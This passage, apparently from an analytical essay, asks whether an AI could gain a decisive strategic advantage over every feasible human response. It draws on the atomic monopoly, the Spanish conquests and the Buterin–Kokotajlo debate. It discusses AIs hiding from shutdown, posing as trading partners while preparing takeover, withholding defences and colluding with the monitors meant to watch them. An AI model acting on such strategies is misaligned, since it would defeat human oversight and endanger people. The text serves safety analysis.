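How much warning defenders get is harder to account for. We should describe a response in terms of things that defenders can observe, such as "unplug every machine in the building when the alarm goes off". Defenders could in principle defeat almost any hidden AI by unplugging exactly the machines it is running on, but this isn't feasible if nobody can tell which machines those are. Describing responses this way also rules out the lucky command discussed at the start, because typing it on purpose requires knowing which command it is. Some responses need much less warning than others. For example, defenders can run regular audits without suspecting any particular AI, but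 they have to notice an attack before they can shut it down.

Defenders also need someone with the authority to act. As pimpale notes, an attacker could prevent nuclear retaliation by killing the leaders who would order it, without destroying any missiles. An AI's first moves could similarly eliminate a response that was feasible when the plan began. The simplest way to handle this is to judge feasibility at the chosen date, before the plan unfolds, and to account for any disruption to the defenders in the plan's probability of success. A plan that reliably kills everyone who could order a shutdown would then have a high probability of success against that response.

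Authority can also be a matter of law. A technician may be able to switch off a data centre but not have permission to do it. If a legislature could grant permission within a week, a shutdown is feasible against a threat that takes a month but not against one that takes an hour. It is less clear whether a shutdown is feasible if the technician would have to break the rules. They could physically do it, and people sometimes break rules in emergencies, so I would count it as feasible but perhaps unlikely.

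Responses that defenders could make but would refuse to make should still be counted, with a very low weight if defenders almost certainly won't make them. If we remove those responses, then the ones defenders would be too slow to agree on, and then the ones they would probably overlook, we are left with little but the response they would actually make, which was one of the two useless options. Bostrom also kept ability apart from willingness when describing the attacker. pimpale instead defines the advantage as the ability plus a plausible political will to halt everyone else's development of stronger technology. On this definition, a weapon that kills 99% of humanity could give a decisive strategic advantage to a terrorist group but not to a democracy, which would never use it.

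Coordination causes the most trouble. Suppose twenty companies each run large data centres, and an AI survives if any one of them stays online. Each company can switch off its own machines, but for all of them to do so on the same night, they need a signal they all trust, a way to check that the others have complied, and probably a promise that nobody will take the customers of those who went first. Without these, a joint shutdown isn't feasible, even though each company could do its part.

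The game-theoretic definitions hide this difficulty because they treat all the defenders as one player, which assumes perfect coordination. An AI that would lose to a perfectly coordinated humanity might easily beat humanity as it is. The set $R_t$ should therefore contain only joint actions that defenders could organise in the time available.

### Whether weaker powers can combine against the strongest

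People most often imagine joint action as a coalition of weaker powers against the strongest. Kokotajlo and Christiano disagreed about such coalitions in 2019, while debating whether one AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage if AI progress resembled the Industrial Revolution at ten to a hundred times the speed. Kokotajlo granted that the second to tenth strongest projects could together beat the strongest. But he said the second to tenth strongest states could also do this to the strongest state, and normally don't. He expected two or three blocs of nearly equal strength instead.

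He also saw a practical obstacle. If a coalition shares its discoveries with the rest of the world, the leader can use those discoveries too, while keeping its own secret. To prevent this, the coalition would need something close to a universal embargo. A coalition with enough political power for that might as well annex the leader or shut it down.

Christiano expected a coalition to look much like the world economy. He expected companies to sell their technology, as he had in his earlier note on Bostrom's book, and he thought a project that refused would have less to invest and fall behind. Kokotajlo replied that investors or a wealthy parent company can keep such a project going for years, which may be long enough. He also thought a single company could spy on the rest of the world more easily than the rest of the world could spy on it, because a large coalition includes more people who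 might leak or sell its secrets.

Christiano agreed that a major power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, but he doubted that smaller groups such as companies could do the same.

In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo withdrew part of his earlier argument because he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If two identical cars accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows, but the gap in time stays at three seconds. If most of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, the gap in time shrinks sharply. Publicly available discoveries are like the wind. A store of secret ideas that once gave a three-year lead gives a lead of less than four months when everyone is innovating ten times faster.

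The rest of the world can shrink a leader's head start without forming a coalition, just by publishing and trading as usual. Kokotajlo concluded that a project responsible for only a small part of general progress would find it very hard to stay three years ahead. But he thought a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage.

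According to balance-of-power theory, no state comes to dominate a system of several states, because the others join forces when they see the danger. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, conclude that much of the conventional wisdom about this fails outside modern Europe, where most of the evidence for it comes from. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, found that over the last five centuries states often formed coalitions against the leading power in Europe, but much less often against the leading sea power in the wider world. When power at sea was more concentrated, the opposing coalitions were fewer and smaller, and states allied with the leader more often than against it.

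Levy and Thompson's explanation is that sea powers care more about access to markets than about taking territory from other great powers. This is worrying if it carries over to AI. An openly hostile AI would threaten every state, so states would have at least as much reason to ally against it as against an invading army. But an AI quietly preparing a takeover would have good reason to act like a trading partner, selling medicines and cheap software.

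The weaker powers also have to trust one another. Byun (2021), in *Regional security cooperation against hegemonic threats*, argues from the case of France and West Germany after 1945 that states facing a common threat are less likely to cooperate closely when power is unevenly divided between them. The second strongest power is usually much stronger than the tenth, so the tenth may reasonably wonder whether helping the second would only replace one dominant power with another.

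Defenders need only what Miller calls the power to preclude a takeover, which may take much less strength than carrying one out. A single state with a reliable way to block a takeover would be enough. Where no state can do this alone, the evidence on coalitions mostly concerns how likely they are to form. If nine states could organise against an AI in time but probably won't, the AI must still be able to beat their coalition to have an advantage against every feasible response. But the coalition would add very little to the defenders' chances if the AI needs an advantage only against the likely responses.

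Counting states may also mislead readers about what a coalition would face. Kokotajlo says in his review that he imagined a company taking over the United States government through lobbying and activism, helped by advanced technology and perhaps some foul play, and never imagined it fighting a war against the government. The company would probably already be controlled by AIs that it had built or bought. The other nine powers would then face an AI with the strongest state's army behind it, and they might not know that anything had changed.

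## Whether any historical power could have beaten every response

The table of plans and responses used invented numbers. A sceptic could say that no real case was available, because no state or conqueror has ever held an advantage that would have beaten everything its opponents could have done. If so, people who warn of a decisive strategic advantage are describing something that nobody has yet observed.

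*Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2023) makes Bostrom's definition more specific, so that an agent has a decisive strategic advantage when it has "effective countermeasures against all possible moves by the opponents". Taken literally, this includes every conceivable response, so a sceptic can easily object that nobody could meet the standard. The sceptic's critique is more interesting if the definition includes only feasible responses.

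Hardly anyone states the critique at full strength, but Wu (2022) comes close in a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*. Like *Against racing to AGI*, Wu doubts that any fixed level of capacity makes an AI dominant, and thinks a small lead is usually not enough. Wu's example is the United States, which had nuclear weapons before the Soviet Union but was not far enough ahead to dominate it.

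Wu also argues that domination takes time. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in 1938, the first atomic bomb exploded in July 1945, and the United States still did not instantly gain control of the world. During such an interval, rivals can start from the same science. Wu thinks they can usually find a way to block domination in less time than the leader needs to achieve it.

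Wu accepts that European ships and guns easily defeated peoples in the Americas, Australia, Africa and Asia who had nothing like them. The critique therefore has to hold up against both the American atomic monopoly, the closest any state has come to being the only one with a superweapon, and the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru, the best-known examples of a few hundred people bringing down an empire.

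### The American atomic monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from the summer of 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. pimpale considers the early Cold War a close analogue of being first to develop superintelligence, partly because both sides knew the American advantage would not last. According to *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle, 2026), the United States had also come through the war relatively unscathed, while continental Europe was in ruins, Britain was close to financial crisis and the Soviet Union was busy with reconstruction.

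Some people wanted to use the advantage before it disappeared. According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. pimpale reports that senior officers also argued for a preventive war, but the idea never went further than a strategy exercise. Dwight Eisenhower objected that there "aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets".

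So Wu's example is weaker than it looks. The United States did not dominate the world after 1945, but it never tried to do so by force. Whether it could have depends on what would have happened if it had attacked.

The United States would have had few atomic bombs to attack with at first. According to declassified figures, it had nine in mid-1946, thirteen in mid-1947 and about fifty in mid-1948. Each was much weaker than later hydrogen bombs, and aircraft had to carry them deep into the Soviet Union, which had a large air force.

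In May 1949 Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon and five other officers gave the Joint Chiefs of Staff the first systematic estimate of whether an atomic attack would decide a war with the Soviet Union. Their report, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, assessed a plan to attack 70 target areas within about 30 days, mainly with atomic bombs. The officers assumed that every bomb would reach its target, because the Joint Chiefs wanted a separate study of the chances of delivery.

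Even on that generous assumption, the officers expected the offensive to cut Soviet industrial capacity by only 30 to 40 per cent, and not permanently. Oil refining would suffer badly, and high-grade aviation fuel would soon run critically short. As many as 2.7 million of the 28 million people in the target cities would die, with another 4 million casualties. The Soviet Union had won the war against Germany despite losing roughly ten times as many lives.

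The officers did not expect the attack alone to make the Soviet leaders surrender or lose control of the population. They thought it would confirm Soviet propaganda to most Soviet people and make them more willing to fight. Soviet forces could still advance rapidly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, though they would weaken as fuel and equipment ran out.

Harmon and his colleagues still wanted the bombs ready for early use. They knew of no other quick way to seriously damage the Soviet war effort, and they thought the shock could help the Allies if armies and psychological warfare followed at once. The Joint Chiefs broadly agreed with the report. They added that some industries, such as oil, would lose more than the average, and that so much destruction so quickly would slow recovery. They regarded the psychological forecasts as informed opinion on a controversial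 matter.

To have an advantage against every feasible response, the United States would have needed a way to counter a rapid Soviet advance into Western Europe, and the officers didn't think the opening offensive provided one. Their judgment is good evidence against a quick victory but weaker evidence about a long war, because they assessed only the first phase of the plan. The United States could have kept making bombs, and the officers allowed that follow-up attacks could deepen the damage to Soviet industry. The services were also competing for money at the time, and their disputes included the value of strategic bombing.

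Commenters had a similar dispute under Katja Grace's summary of Bostrom's chapter. JoshuaFox suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities in the first year and then replenishing its stock of bombs while the Soviet Union was off balance. Lumifer replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities would not have crippled it, even if the bombers had got through. Lumifer added that it would probably have overrun the rest of Europe in return.

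The size of the early stockpile supports Lumifer's view, at least for the first few years. Grace found JoshuaFox's scenario plausible but pointed out that the United States was already a large part of the world, and that a small group within it would have found domination much harder. A third commenter, Larks, thought the United States would probably have refused a gamble with equal chances of global dominance and destruction, whereas an AI that didn't mind risk might have taken it.

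The monopoly didn't even stop the Soviet Union from tightening its hold on Eastern Europe or blockading West Berlin from June 1948 to May 1949, though the United States strongly opposed both. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nitze's "Bludgeon"* describes President Truman's shock at these actions. Soviet leaders may have judged, correctly, that the Americans would not start an atomic war over Berlin. In that case, these events are evidence more of American willingness to use atomic weapons than of American strength.

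Meanwhile the Soviet Union built its own bomb, helped by information from its spies. This response was feasible from the start, and it ended the American monopoly. The United States could probably have prevented it only by going to war or by persuading Stalin to accept inspections. *Superintelligence Strategy* uses "strategic monopoly" for a position in which one state's rivals are subject to its will. The United States never held that position during its four years as the only state with the bomb.

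### Cortés and Pizarro

The Spanish conquests are a harder case for the sceptic. Kokotajlo, who says he is not a historian, argues in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020) that these conquests make it more plausible that a small AI could take over the world.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, intending to conquer an empire of several million people. He fought some of the peoples he met on the way and allied with others. In the capital, Tenochtitlan, he took the emperor hostage in his own palace and ruled through him. He then had to leave for the coast to defeat a Spanish force twice the size of his own that had come to arrest him. When the people of the capital rebelled in 1520, the Spaniards fought their way out with heavy losses. They took shelter with the Tlaxcalans, who had been thinking about rebelling against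 the Aztecs. A year later the Spaniards returned and took the city.

Francisco Pizarro had even fewer men, 168, when he entered Inca territory in 1532 during a civil war and a devastating epidemic. He promised the emperor that he came in peace, then ambushed him at their meeting and took him hostage. The emperor's army held back, perhaps for fear of getting him killed. Pizarro gave orders through his captive for months, then murdered him and took the city of Cuzco with the help of some Inca generals.

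Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region despite having a tiny fraction of the region's resources, little local knowledge and leaders who constantly quarrel. The conquistadors' technological advantage was too small to explain their success on its own. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and gone home. He guesses that the Spaniards were also better at strategy and diplomacy, because they had experience of conquest and their opponents had never faced an invasion of this kind. An AI might similarly need only somewhat better software for drones, cyberattacks and propaganda, with no new physical technology.

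Some readers, including Matthew Barnett, objected that Kokotajlo had neglected disease. Smallpox killed mainly local people, who had no immunity to it, and in Peru an epidemic had probably killed the previous emperor and set off the civil war that Pizarro found. Kokotajlo added a caveat that such conquests happen in times of chaos and disruption, but withdrew it after reading three long history books on the subject.

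How much disease contributed to the Spanish victory depends on how badly it damaged the empire's ability to fight, as well as on how many people it killed. An empire of five million that lost nine people in ten would still have a thousand for every one of Cortés's 500 men. If its fighting strength fell by the same nine-tenths, disease would explain only a small part of the victory. But an epidemic can also kill commanders, disrupt supply and set the survivors against one another, so a state can lose nearly all its power while many of its people are still alive. Smallpox reached central Mexico only after Cortés had entered the capital and captured the emperor, so it can't explain how he got that far, though it may well explain how he eventually won.

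Kokotajlo's third conqueror, Afonso de Albuquerque, had no epidemic or civil war to help him. By 1513 he had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers and sometimes against enemies with more cannons than he had. His success is a good reason not to attribute the conquerors' victories to disease alone. But Afonso only wanted the ports, and taking a port is much easier than ruling the empire behind it.

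Local allies are a bigger problem for the claim that a few hundred men conquered an empire. Cortés made the final assault on Tenochtitlan with about 1,000 Spaniards and somewhere between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, so about 99% of his fighters were not Spanish. In the discussion under Grace's summary, Kokotajlo replied that an AI would have allies too, and that its takeover might look like a world war between human factions in which the AI advised one side and somehow ended up in charge.

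His answer is a persuasive warning that a conqueror can start small, but it doesn't show that the conqueror would have won whatever anyone did. If Cortés needed the Tlaxcalans, they could have stopped him by refusing to help. Another commenter, SteveG, drew a similar conclusion from the hostages and the diseases, that the Spaniards' victory doesn't clearly show that they had a decisive strategic advantage.

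### What could have stopped the conquerors

Some of the responses that would probably have stopped Pizarro and his 168 soldiers required almost no knowledge of Europe. The Inca emperor could have refused to meet armed strangers, or had his army disarm them first. He didn't need to understand gunpowder, because keeping armed strangers away from a ruler is sensible whoever they are. His army had far more than enough men to enforce this rule.

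The Incas were unlikely to treat Pizarro as a serious threat. According to Kokotajlo, they seem to have thought he lacked the will, or perhaps the ability, to kidnap an emperor surrounded by his own people. They had just won a civil war, and a small party of foreigners offering gifts and information hardly looked like the next great danger.

In Mexico the defenders found a response that worked for a while. In 1520 the people of Tenochtitlan attacked the Spaniards, killed many of them and drove the rest out. An attack on this scale a few months earlier, before Cortés had recruited the soldiers sent to arrest him, might have destroyed the expedition. The Aztecs had enough men to attack then, but Cortés was holding their emperor.

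A common front between the Aztecs and the Tlaxcalans would have been even more effective but was much less feasible. The Tlaxcalans had good reason to hate Aztec rule. They couldn't have known that the Spaniards would later break their treaties and dominate the whole region, so an alliance with Cortés looked attractive. Neither people could have used quarantine to protect itself from smallpox without understanding how the disease spread.

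By 1536, four years after the ambush, the Incas had learned what they were fighting and could beat Spanish soldiers in the field. Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet ruler in Peru, escaped and led a rebellion that wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements. But his forces failed to retake the capital, and he gave up as his followers lost heart. The same response would have been more than enough in 1532, but it was too weak once the Spaniards had local allies, control of the capital and more men on the way.

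So neither Cortés nor Pizarro had an advantage against every feasible response. They may have had one against the likely responses, though that is hard to distinguish from luck in hindsight. Kokotajlo thinks luck is a poor explanation, because three such conquerors came from the same small region within a few decades and few attempts failed. But a list of the conquistadors people remember leaves out most of the failures. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated on the coast, later led about 300 men into the interior of Florida, and only four of them reached Mexico.

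This distinction made little difference to the Incas, because a conqueror still wins if nobody makes the response that would defeat it. Showing that no historical power could have beaten every response is therefore little comfort if conquest has never required that ability.

### Wars between strong and weak sides

In *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001), the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft studied how often a side's choice of response matters. He used a much larger sample than two or three famous cases, which are too few to answer the question. The paper opens with the boxing match in which Muhammad Ali let George Foreman, the harder puncher, wear himself out, then knocked him out in the eighth round. Arreguín-Toft argues that a weak side's strategy can similarly make a strong side's power irrelevant.

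His sample covers wars since 1800 in which one side was at least five times stronger than the other, measured by population and armed forces. In his 2005 book, also called *How the Weak Win Wars*, he notes that "strong" and "weak" only mean anything for a particular pair of opponents. The French Ministry of Defence's *Fiche de lecture « How the Weak Win Wars »* (2013), a reading note on the book, gives the results by half-century:

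| Period | Wars | Strong side won | Weak side won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 88.2% | 11.8% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 79.5% | 20.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 65.1% | 34.9% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 48.8% | 51.2% |

Sides with at least five times their opponent's resources won about 71% of these wars overall, so strength helped. But in the second half of the twentieth century, they were no more likely to win than to lose.

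Arreguín-Toft explains the pattern by sorting strategies into two kinds. A direct strategy targets the enemy's armed forces and ability to fight, as in a conventional invasion or defence. An indirect strategy targets the enemy's will to fight. The usual example is guerrilla warfare for a weak side and systematic violence against civilians for a strong one. In the 2001 article, strong sides won 76% of wars in which both sides used the same kind of strategy, but weak sides won 63% of wars in which the two sides used different kinds.

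His explanation is that a weak army usually loses quickly if it meets a strong one in open battle. If it avoids battle and survives, the war drags on, and the stronger country may decide that winning isn't worth the cost. The strong side has the same resources in both cases, but what it can achieve with them depends on how the weak side responds. Baldwin made the same point about Vietnam, and evidence from about two hundred wars now supports it.

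Coding each war as a single pair of strategies takes judgement, because armies change their methods during a long war, and a researcher who already knows who won may be tempted to see the strategy that fits the outcome. Weak sides also don't choose their strategies at random. A movement with mountains to hide in and a foreign government supplying its weapons is more likely both to choose guerrilla warfare and to survive, so some of the success attributed to the strategy may be due to these advantages. The sample also leaves out weak states that saw no hope and gave in without fighting, which probably makes weak sides look more successful than they were.

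These results may apply poorly to AI, because many weak sides won when a distant and much richer country got tired of the war and went home. An AI attempting a takeover may have no voters who could turn against the war and no home to withdraw to. Guerrillas who hold out for ten years against a foreign army may eventually get their country back, but they may gain nothing by holding out against an AI that loses little by waiting. Results at a ratio of five to one may also be a poor guide to much larger gaps. Even when the two sides used different approaches, strong sides won more than a third of the time, so a clever strategy did not guarantee victory for the weak side at the ratios Arreguín-Toft studied.

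### From "no precedent" to "no AI could"

None of the powers in these cases could clearly have beaten every response, but that doesn't show that no AI could. The historical record is good evidence about contests between human beings, who thought at about the same speed and could understand each other's inventions once they had seen them. If an advanced AI differed from people much more than the Spaniards differed from the Aztecs, the record wouldn't cover it.

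Humanity's power over chimpanzees is a precedent. Chimpanzees are stronger than people and live in organised groups, but they could do nothing to stop people from taking over a forest if people were determined to. Whether an AI could ever have that much power over humanity is a separate question, but a sceptic can't dismiss the possibility by listing human wars.

The same argument could also have been made against the atomic bomb in 1944, when no single bomb had ever destroyed a city. pimpale points out that H. G. Wells had foreseen atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, because the physics of his day already suggested that radioactive material contained an enormous amount of energy. The lack of a precedent counts for less when there is a specific reason to expect something new.

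History does give some reason to doubt that a small lead would be enough, and Takahashi offers an explanation. An agent that wants to dominate others must predict what they will do and stay ahead of them. Many prediction problems become exponentially harder as they grow, so an agent with twice the computing power may predict only slightly further ahead. He concludes that an agent would need orders of magnitude more computing power than others with similar physical resources to be sure of not being outwitted. This fits Wu's view that small gaps don't confer dominance, though it doesn't rule out that a very large gap could. Takahashi also allows that a lucky temporary lead could become permanent if the leader used it to pull further ahead before the others caught up.

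No one knows how large a lead a state would have needed to overcome all the others. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Kokotajlo argued that each great power of 1910 failed to conquer the world because the others resisted, and that technology thirty years ahead of everyone else's would have been enough to overcome them. One objection is that the leading power's tanks would have run out of fuel. Germany had limited fuel reserves even in 1939, and the industry of 1910 could not have supplied a modern army. No great power has ever had such a lead over all the others, so the claim can't be tested against history.

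The required gap also changes as defenders change. According to the EA Forum entry on the concept, a technology that would have let someone dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. This weakens the historical evidence on both sides. An ancient conqueror's failure to rule the world may have had more to do with slow ships than with effective resistance, and an advantage that worked against Mexico in 1521 might fail against people with radio, vaccines and some knowledge of what to expect.

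The historical record is a better guide to how people misjudge advantages than to whether any power could have beaten every response. Someone who counted only soldiers in 1519 would have backed the Aztecs against the Spanish, and someone who counted only atomic bombs in early 1949 might have expected the Soviet Union to surrender to the United States. The first would have underestimated the attacker and the second would have overestimated it, both because they added up resources without asking what the other side would do. Good information doesn't always help. The CIA's *Estimate of the Effects of the Soviet Possession of the Atomic Bomb* assessed one known weapon in the hands of one known state, yet the intelligence organisations of the State Department, the Army, the Navy and the Air Force all dissented, disagreeing with one another as well as with the CIA.

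## How defenders' own AI changes the advantage

An AI able to threaten the whole world would probably come from an industry that had also given the AI's opponents much better tools than they have today. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks *AI 2027* overlooks this. In that well-known scenario, which Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, companies build superhuman AI within a few years. In the worse of its two endings, an AI called Consensus-1 gains control of the world and then, in mid-2030, kills almost everyone with engineered diseases.

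In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin objects that the leading AI's powers grow enormously in the AI 2027 scenario while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. Yet the scenario also includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. Buterin expects superhuman AI to arrive later than 2027, but he sets aside that disagreement and the question of whether the AI would be hostile to ask what would happen if both attackers and defenders had the benefit of AI.

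### Disease, computers and persuasion

Epidemiologists describe how easily a disease spreads by its reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects when nobody is immune. If defences push the number below 1, outbreaks die out. Buterin guesses that better ventilation, air filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light could cut transmission by a factor of four. If people learned within hours that they were infected and stayed at home, that might cut it by another factor of three, and slightly stronger immune defences in the airways by 1.5. If the three effects are independent, they multiply:

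$4 \times 3 \times 1.5 = 18$

Buterin puts the combined reduction in transmission at perhaps 10 to 20 times and says this would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. Each measles case is usually estimated to infect 12 to 18 people, so a tenfold reduction would be too small, though an 18-fold reduction would be just about enough. The scenario's diseases also spread without symptoms until the AI triggers them. If nobody knew they were infected, the factor of three would disappear and the reduction would be only sixfold. To address this, Buterin proposes equipment that constantly reads the genetic material in the environment and raises an alarm at any unfamiliar virus.

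He doesn't think people would come through such an attack unharmed. But an AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, so a high chance that its attack would at least partly fail might deter it.

Buterin is more optimistic about computer security than most experts, as he admits. An attacker with sole access to a superhuman bug-finding tool will find plenty of bugs, but if everyone has the tool, developers can run it on their own code before releasing it and leave the attacker nothing to exploit. He expects bugs to survive where people have trouble saying what they want a program to do, and in software that nobody needs to be very secure, but he thinks the systems that keep people alive could be almost free of them. Part of his evidence is a falling trend in bugs per thousand lines of code, which he took from a survey compiled by an AI research tool, so this evidence deserves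 little weight. His better argument is that if the scenario's hundred million superintelligent copies, thinking at 2,400 times human speed, can't together write secure code, then superintelligence is much less powerful than described in the scenario.

An AI might also persuade people that they don't need defences, or that anyone who builds them is a criminal. Buterin's remedy is an AI that runs on a person's own device, is loyal to that person and checks what others tell them. The persuading AI would then face a person whose adviser is almost as intelligent as it is. He doubts that everyone could have such an adviser in time. But if the important decisions are all made within a few years, it may be enough for politicians, civil servants and some company staff to have one.

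According to Buterin, these measures can protect more than a few enthusiasts only under three conditions:

- Local authorities that the attacking AI doesn't control are in charge of physical security.
- The AI can't disable everyone's defences at once by hacking them.
- The AI doesn't control public information so completely that nobody wants to build defences.

He thinks the condition about local authorities may or may not be met, depending on whether governments all come to rely on one supplier. He argues against people who regard the other two conditions as hopeless.

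He concludes that the leading AI's ability to eliminate everyone else is "a knob whose position is very much up for debate", and that people can change it. In the earlier table of plans and responses, that would mean lowering some of the AI's probabilities of success or adding responses that defenders can't make today.

### Who would build the defences

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the essay on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, and replied point by point. He agreed that careful preparation could foil any particular plan of attack and that real events would probably be messier than his scenario. But he doubted that anyone would be in a position to prepare.

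He thinks AIs could cure cancer and still leave defences weak. In his scenario, the leading companies buy, join with or crush their competitors during 2028, so nearly all the new technology comes from AIs that are secretly working against people. Those AIs could neglect whatever would obstruct a takeover. Another commenter added that they could also supply poor versions of it, and a third, Viliam, imagined an AI selling air filters that stop every virus except the one it intends to use.

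This reply weakens Buterin's argument about secure code. A hundred million superintelligent copies could perhaps write flawless software, but people would get it only if the copies wanted them to have it. The idea of a loyal adviser has the same problem. Kokotajlo asked where American leaders would get one, since they would have no good reason to trust the leading company's AI, and the Chinese rival had been racing just as hard. He challenged Buterin to write a scenario and predicted that it would struggle to explain who builds the advisers. He argued that nobody would have the skill before 2028, and that by then the leading AI might already be undermining anyone who tried.

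Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of rapid AI progress, replied that an AI holding back useful defences would risk being caught. A company could ask its AI for the fifty most promising defensive projects and separately ask human experts for fifty. If the experts listed an excellent idea that the AI had left out, that would be some evidence that the AI was holding back. The company could then train it to stop, which might also remove its hostile aims.

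Kokotajlo didn't think people would agree on which omissions were suspicious. He compared the AI with OpenAI, whose critics worry that a few people could gain unaccountable power through it. Outside experts could list the ten best ways for OpenAI to prevent this, and the company might well be pursuing none of them. Few people would take that as proof of bad intentions. An AI could likewise pay for many impressive defensive projects and leave out the ones that would stop it.

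Lukas Finnveden, another participant, thought the comparison depended on who was applying the pressure. A few charities couldn't change OpenAI's behaviour, but the United States government and most of civil society together probably could. A company's staff has comparable power over its own AIs. Kokotajlo agreed that this would be true if a company's whole staff distrusted its AI, but he expected the leadership to trust it and only a few junior employees to be worried.

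Davidson's check would work best for defences that people can evaluate themselves, so those are the safest to take from an AI they don't trust. People already understand ventilation and ultraviolet lamps well enough to notice if an AI never proposed them or if the lamps didn't work. A subtle flaw in a million lines of code is much harder to find. A mathematical proof that the code is secure would help, though Thane Ruthenis argues that a superintelligence could exploit errors in the software that checks the proof, or in people's understanding of what it proves.

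### Whether rival AIs would take people's side

Much of this would matter less if people could get defences from an AI that had no part in the plot. Kokotajlo says he would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader even while progress was accelerating, and at least one of them had trustworthy AIs. He thinks this is unlikely, because making an AI trustworthy would set a company back by more than three months. He fears that defenders six months behind would lose, perhaps because the stronger AI had thought of a strategy they hadn't.

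Davidson found a six-month delay much less alarming, because new factories and equipment take years to spread through the world. In his essay, Buterin similarly argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest can surely install sensors, lamps and filters in people's buildings.

Whether the delay matters depends on the plan of attack. An AI that needs its own factories and robots before it can do without people has to wait for construction, just as the defenders do. One that needs only software, or a disease that a small laboratory can make, may be ready years before the filters are in place. Kokotajlo agrees that slower AI development would leave more room for defences.

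He also distinguishes surviving an attack from winning the war that follows. A power grid that resists superhuman hacking would help France survive the first day, but France would still have to defeat a robot army built by the world's two largest economies. Finnveden suggested that governments might buy military AI from several companies, so that different AIs would run different units and none would command the whole force.

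But he thought a more basic problem was that the AIs in all the units might be hostile. Companies train their models with similar methods on similar data, so a mistake that makes one model hostile could easily do the same to the others. The AIs might then overthrow people together and divide what they gain.

Davidson asked why AIs plotting a takeover would make a deal with one another rather than with people. A single AI that changed sides could expose all the others. People can offer contracts that courts will enforce, while the AIs would rely on promises from partners already deceiving everyone else. An AI that gained little from more resources might also accept a modest payment from people.

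Ruthenis replied that people couldn't check or enforce a bargain with a superintelligence, which would betray them once it no longer needed them. Finnveden supported trying to make deals but didn't expect them to prevent a takeover reliably. He thought the AIs could arrange for each of them to keep some bargaining power after a takeover, so they wouldn't have to depend on promises. He also thought it less than 50% likely that people would offer AIs a large share of future resources, even if doing so would certainly prevent a takeover. Once AIs passed some level of ability, he expected that people could no longer judge which AI's accusations were true. Davidson hoped that some evidence would stay easy to understand, such as an AI's attempt to copy itself out of the company's computers.

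Neither side of this exchange has evidence from AIs nearly as capable as the ones they are discussing. Still, the exchange shows that the number of AI companies is a poor measure of how safe people are. Ten companies whose AIs all become hostile for the same reason may protect people less than two companies that train their AIs in very different ways.

### A world that weaker AIs have already changed

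Carlsmith agrees with part of Buterin's criticism. He finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligent AI would have a decisive strategic advantage if progress were extremely fast. But he doesn't think this is obvious, because slightly weaker AIs would already have changed the world before it arrived, and some of their work would have made a takeover harder.

Some of those weaker AIs would be in the same company. People could have used earlier generations, perhaps in very large numbers, to improve the company's computer security and look for holes in the systems that monitor new models. These AIs might also monitor the superintelligence once it was running. Other companies' AIs would be improving quickly too, unless one project had already absorbed the rest. Carlsmith adds that it is unclear how much advantage real superintelligence gives over many fast, easily copied AIs that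 are only somewhat better than people.

An AI's advantage should therefore be judged against the defenders who will exist when it does. A superintelligence, for example, will probably never face the computer networks of 2026.

Carlsmith also warns that his optimism depends on the AIs that would do the defending. Restricting what a superintelligence can do probably takes a lot of near-superintelligent work. People would have to get this work from AIs that might also seek power, and the situation would be dire if those AIs joined the one they were guarding, or if each stopped following instructions. An AI assigned to watch another might knowingly approve a step in a takeover. The two could coordinate without exchanging messages if each could predict what the other would do.

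Defenders' weaker AIs may prevent any single AI from having a decisive advantage but still leave a group of AIs with one. Copies of the same model are especially poor guards against one another, because they probably share any flaw in their motives. AIs from companies with different training methods should be less likely to fail together, though Carlsmith expects some correlation even among them.

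Carlsmith also mentions AI helpers that might not seek power. Looking for backdoors in a program, or judging whether an action is suspicious, doesn't seem to require an AI with long-term goals. Ordinary tools that people can inspect may also do some of the work. In areas where defence is easier than attack, a weaker AI might be enough to contain a stronger one. These options would reduce defenders' dependence on ambitious AIs, but he doesn't expect them to eliminate it.

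### Copying the attacker's strategy

Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption is a more general reason to think that defenders with good AI could keep up. The name comes from a game theory proof about games such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy as if playing second. Both players would win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have a winning strategy.

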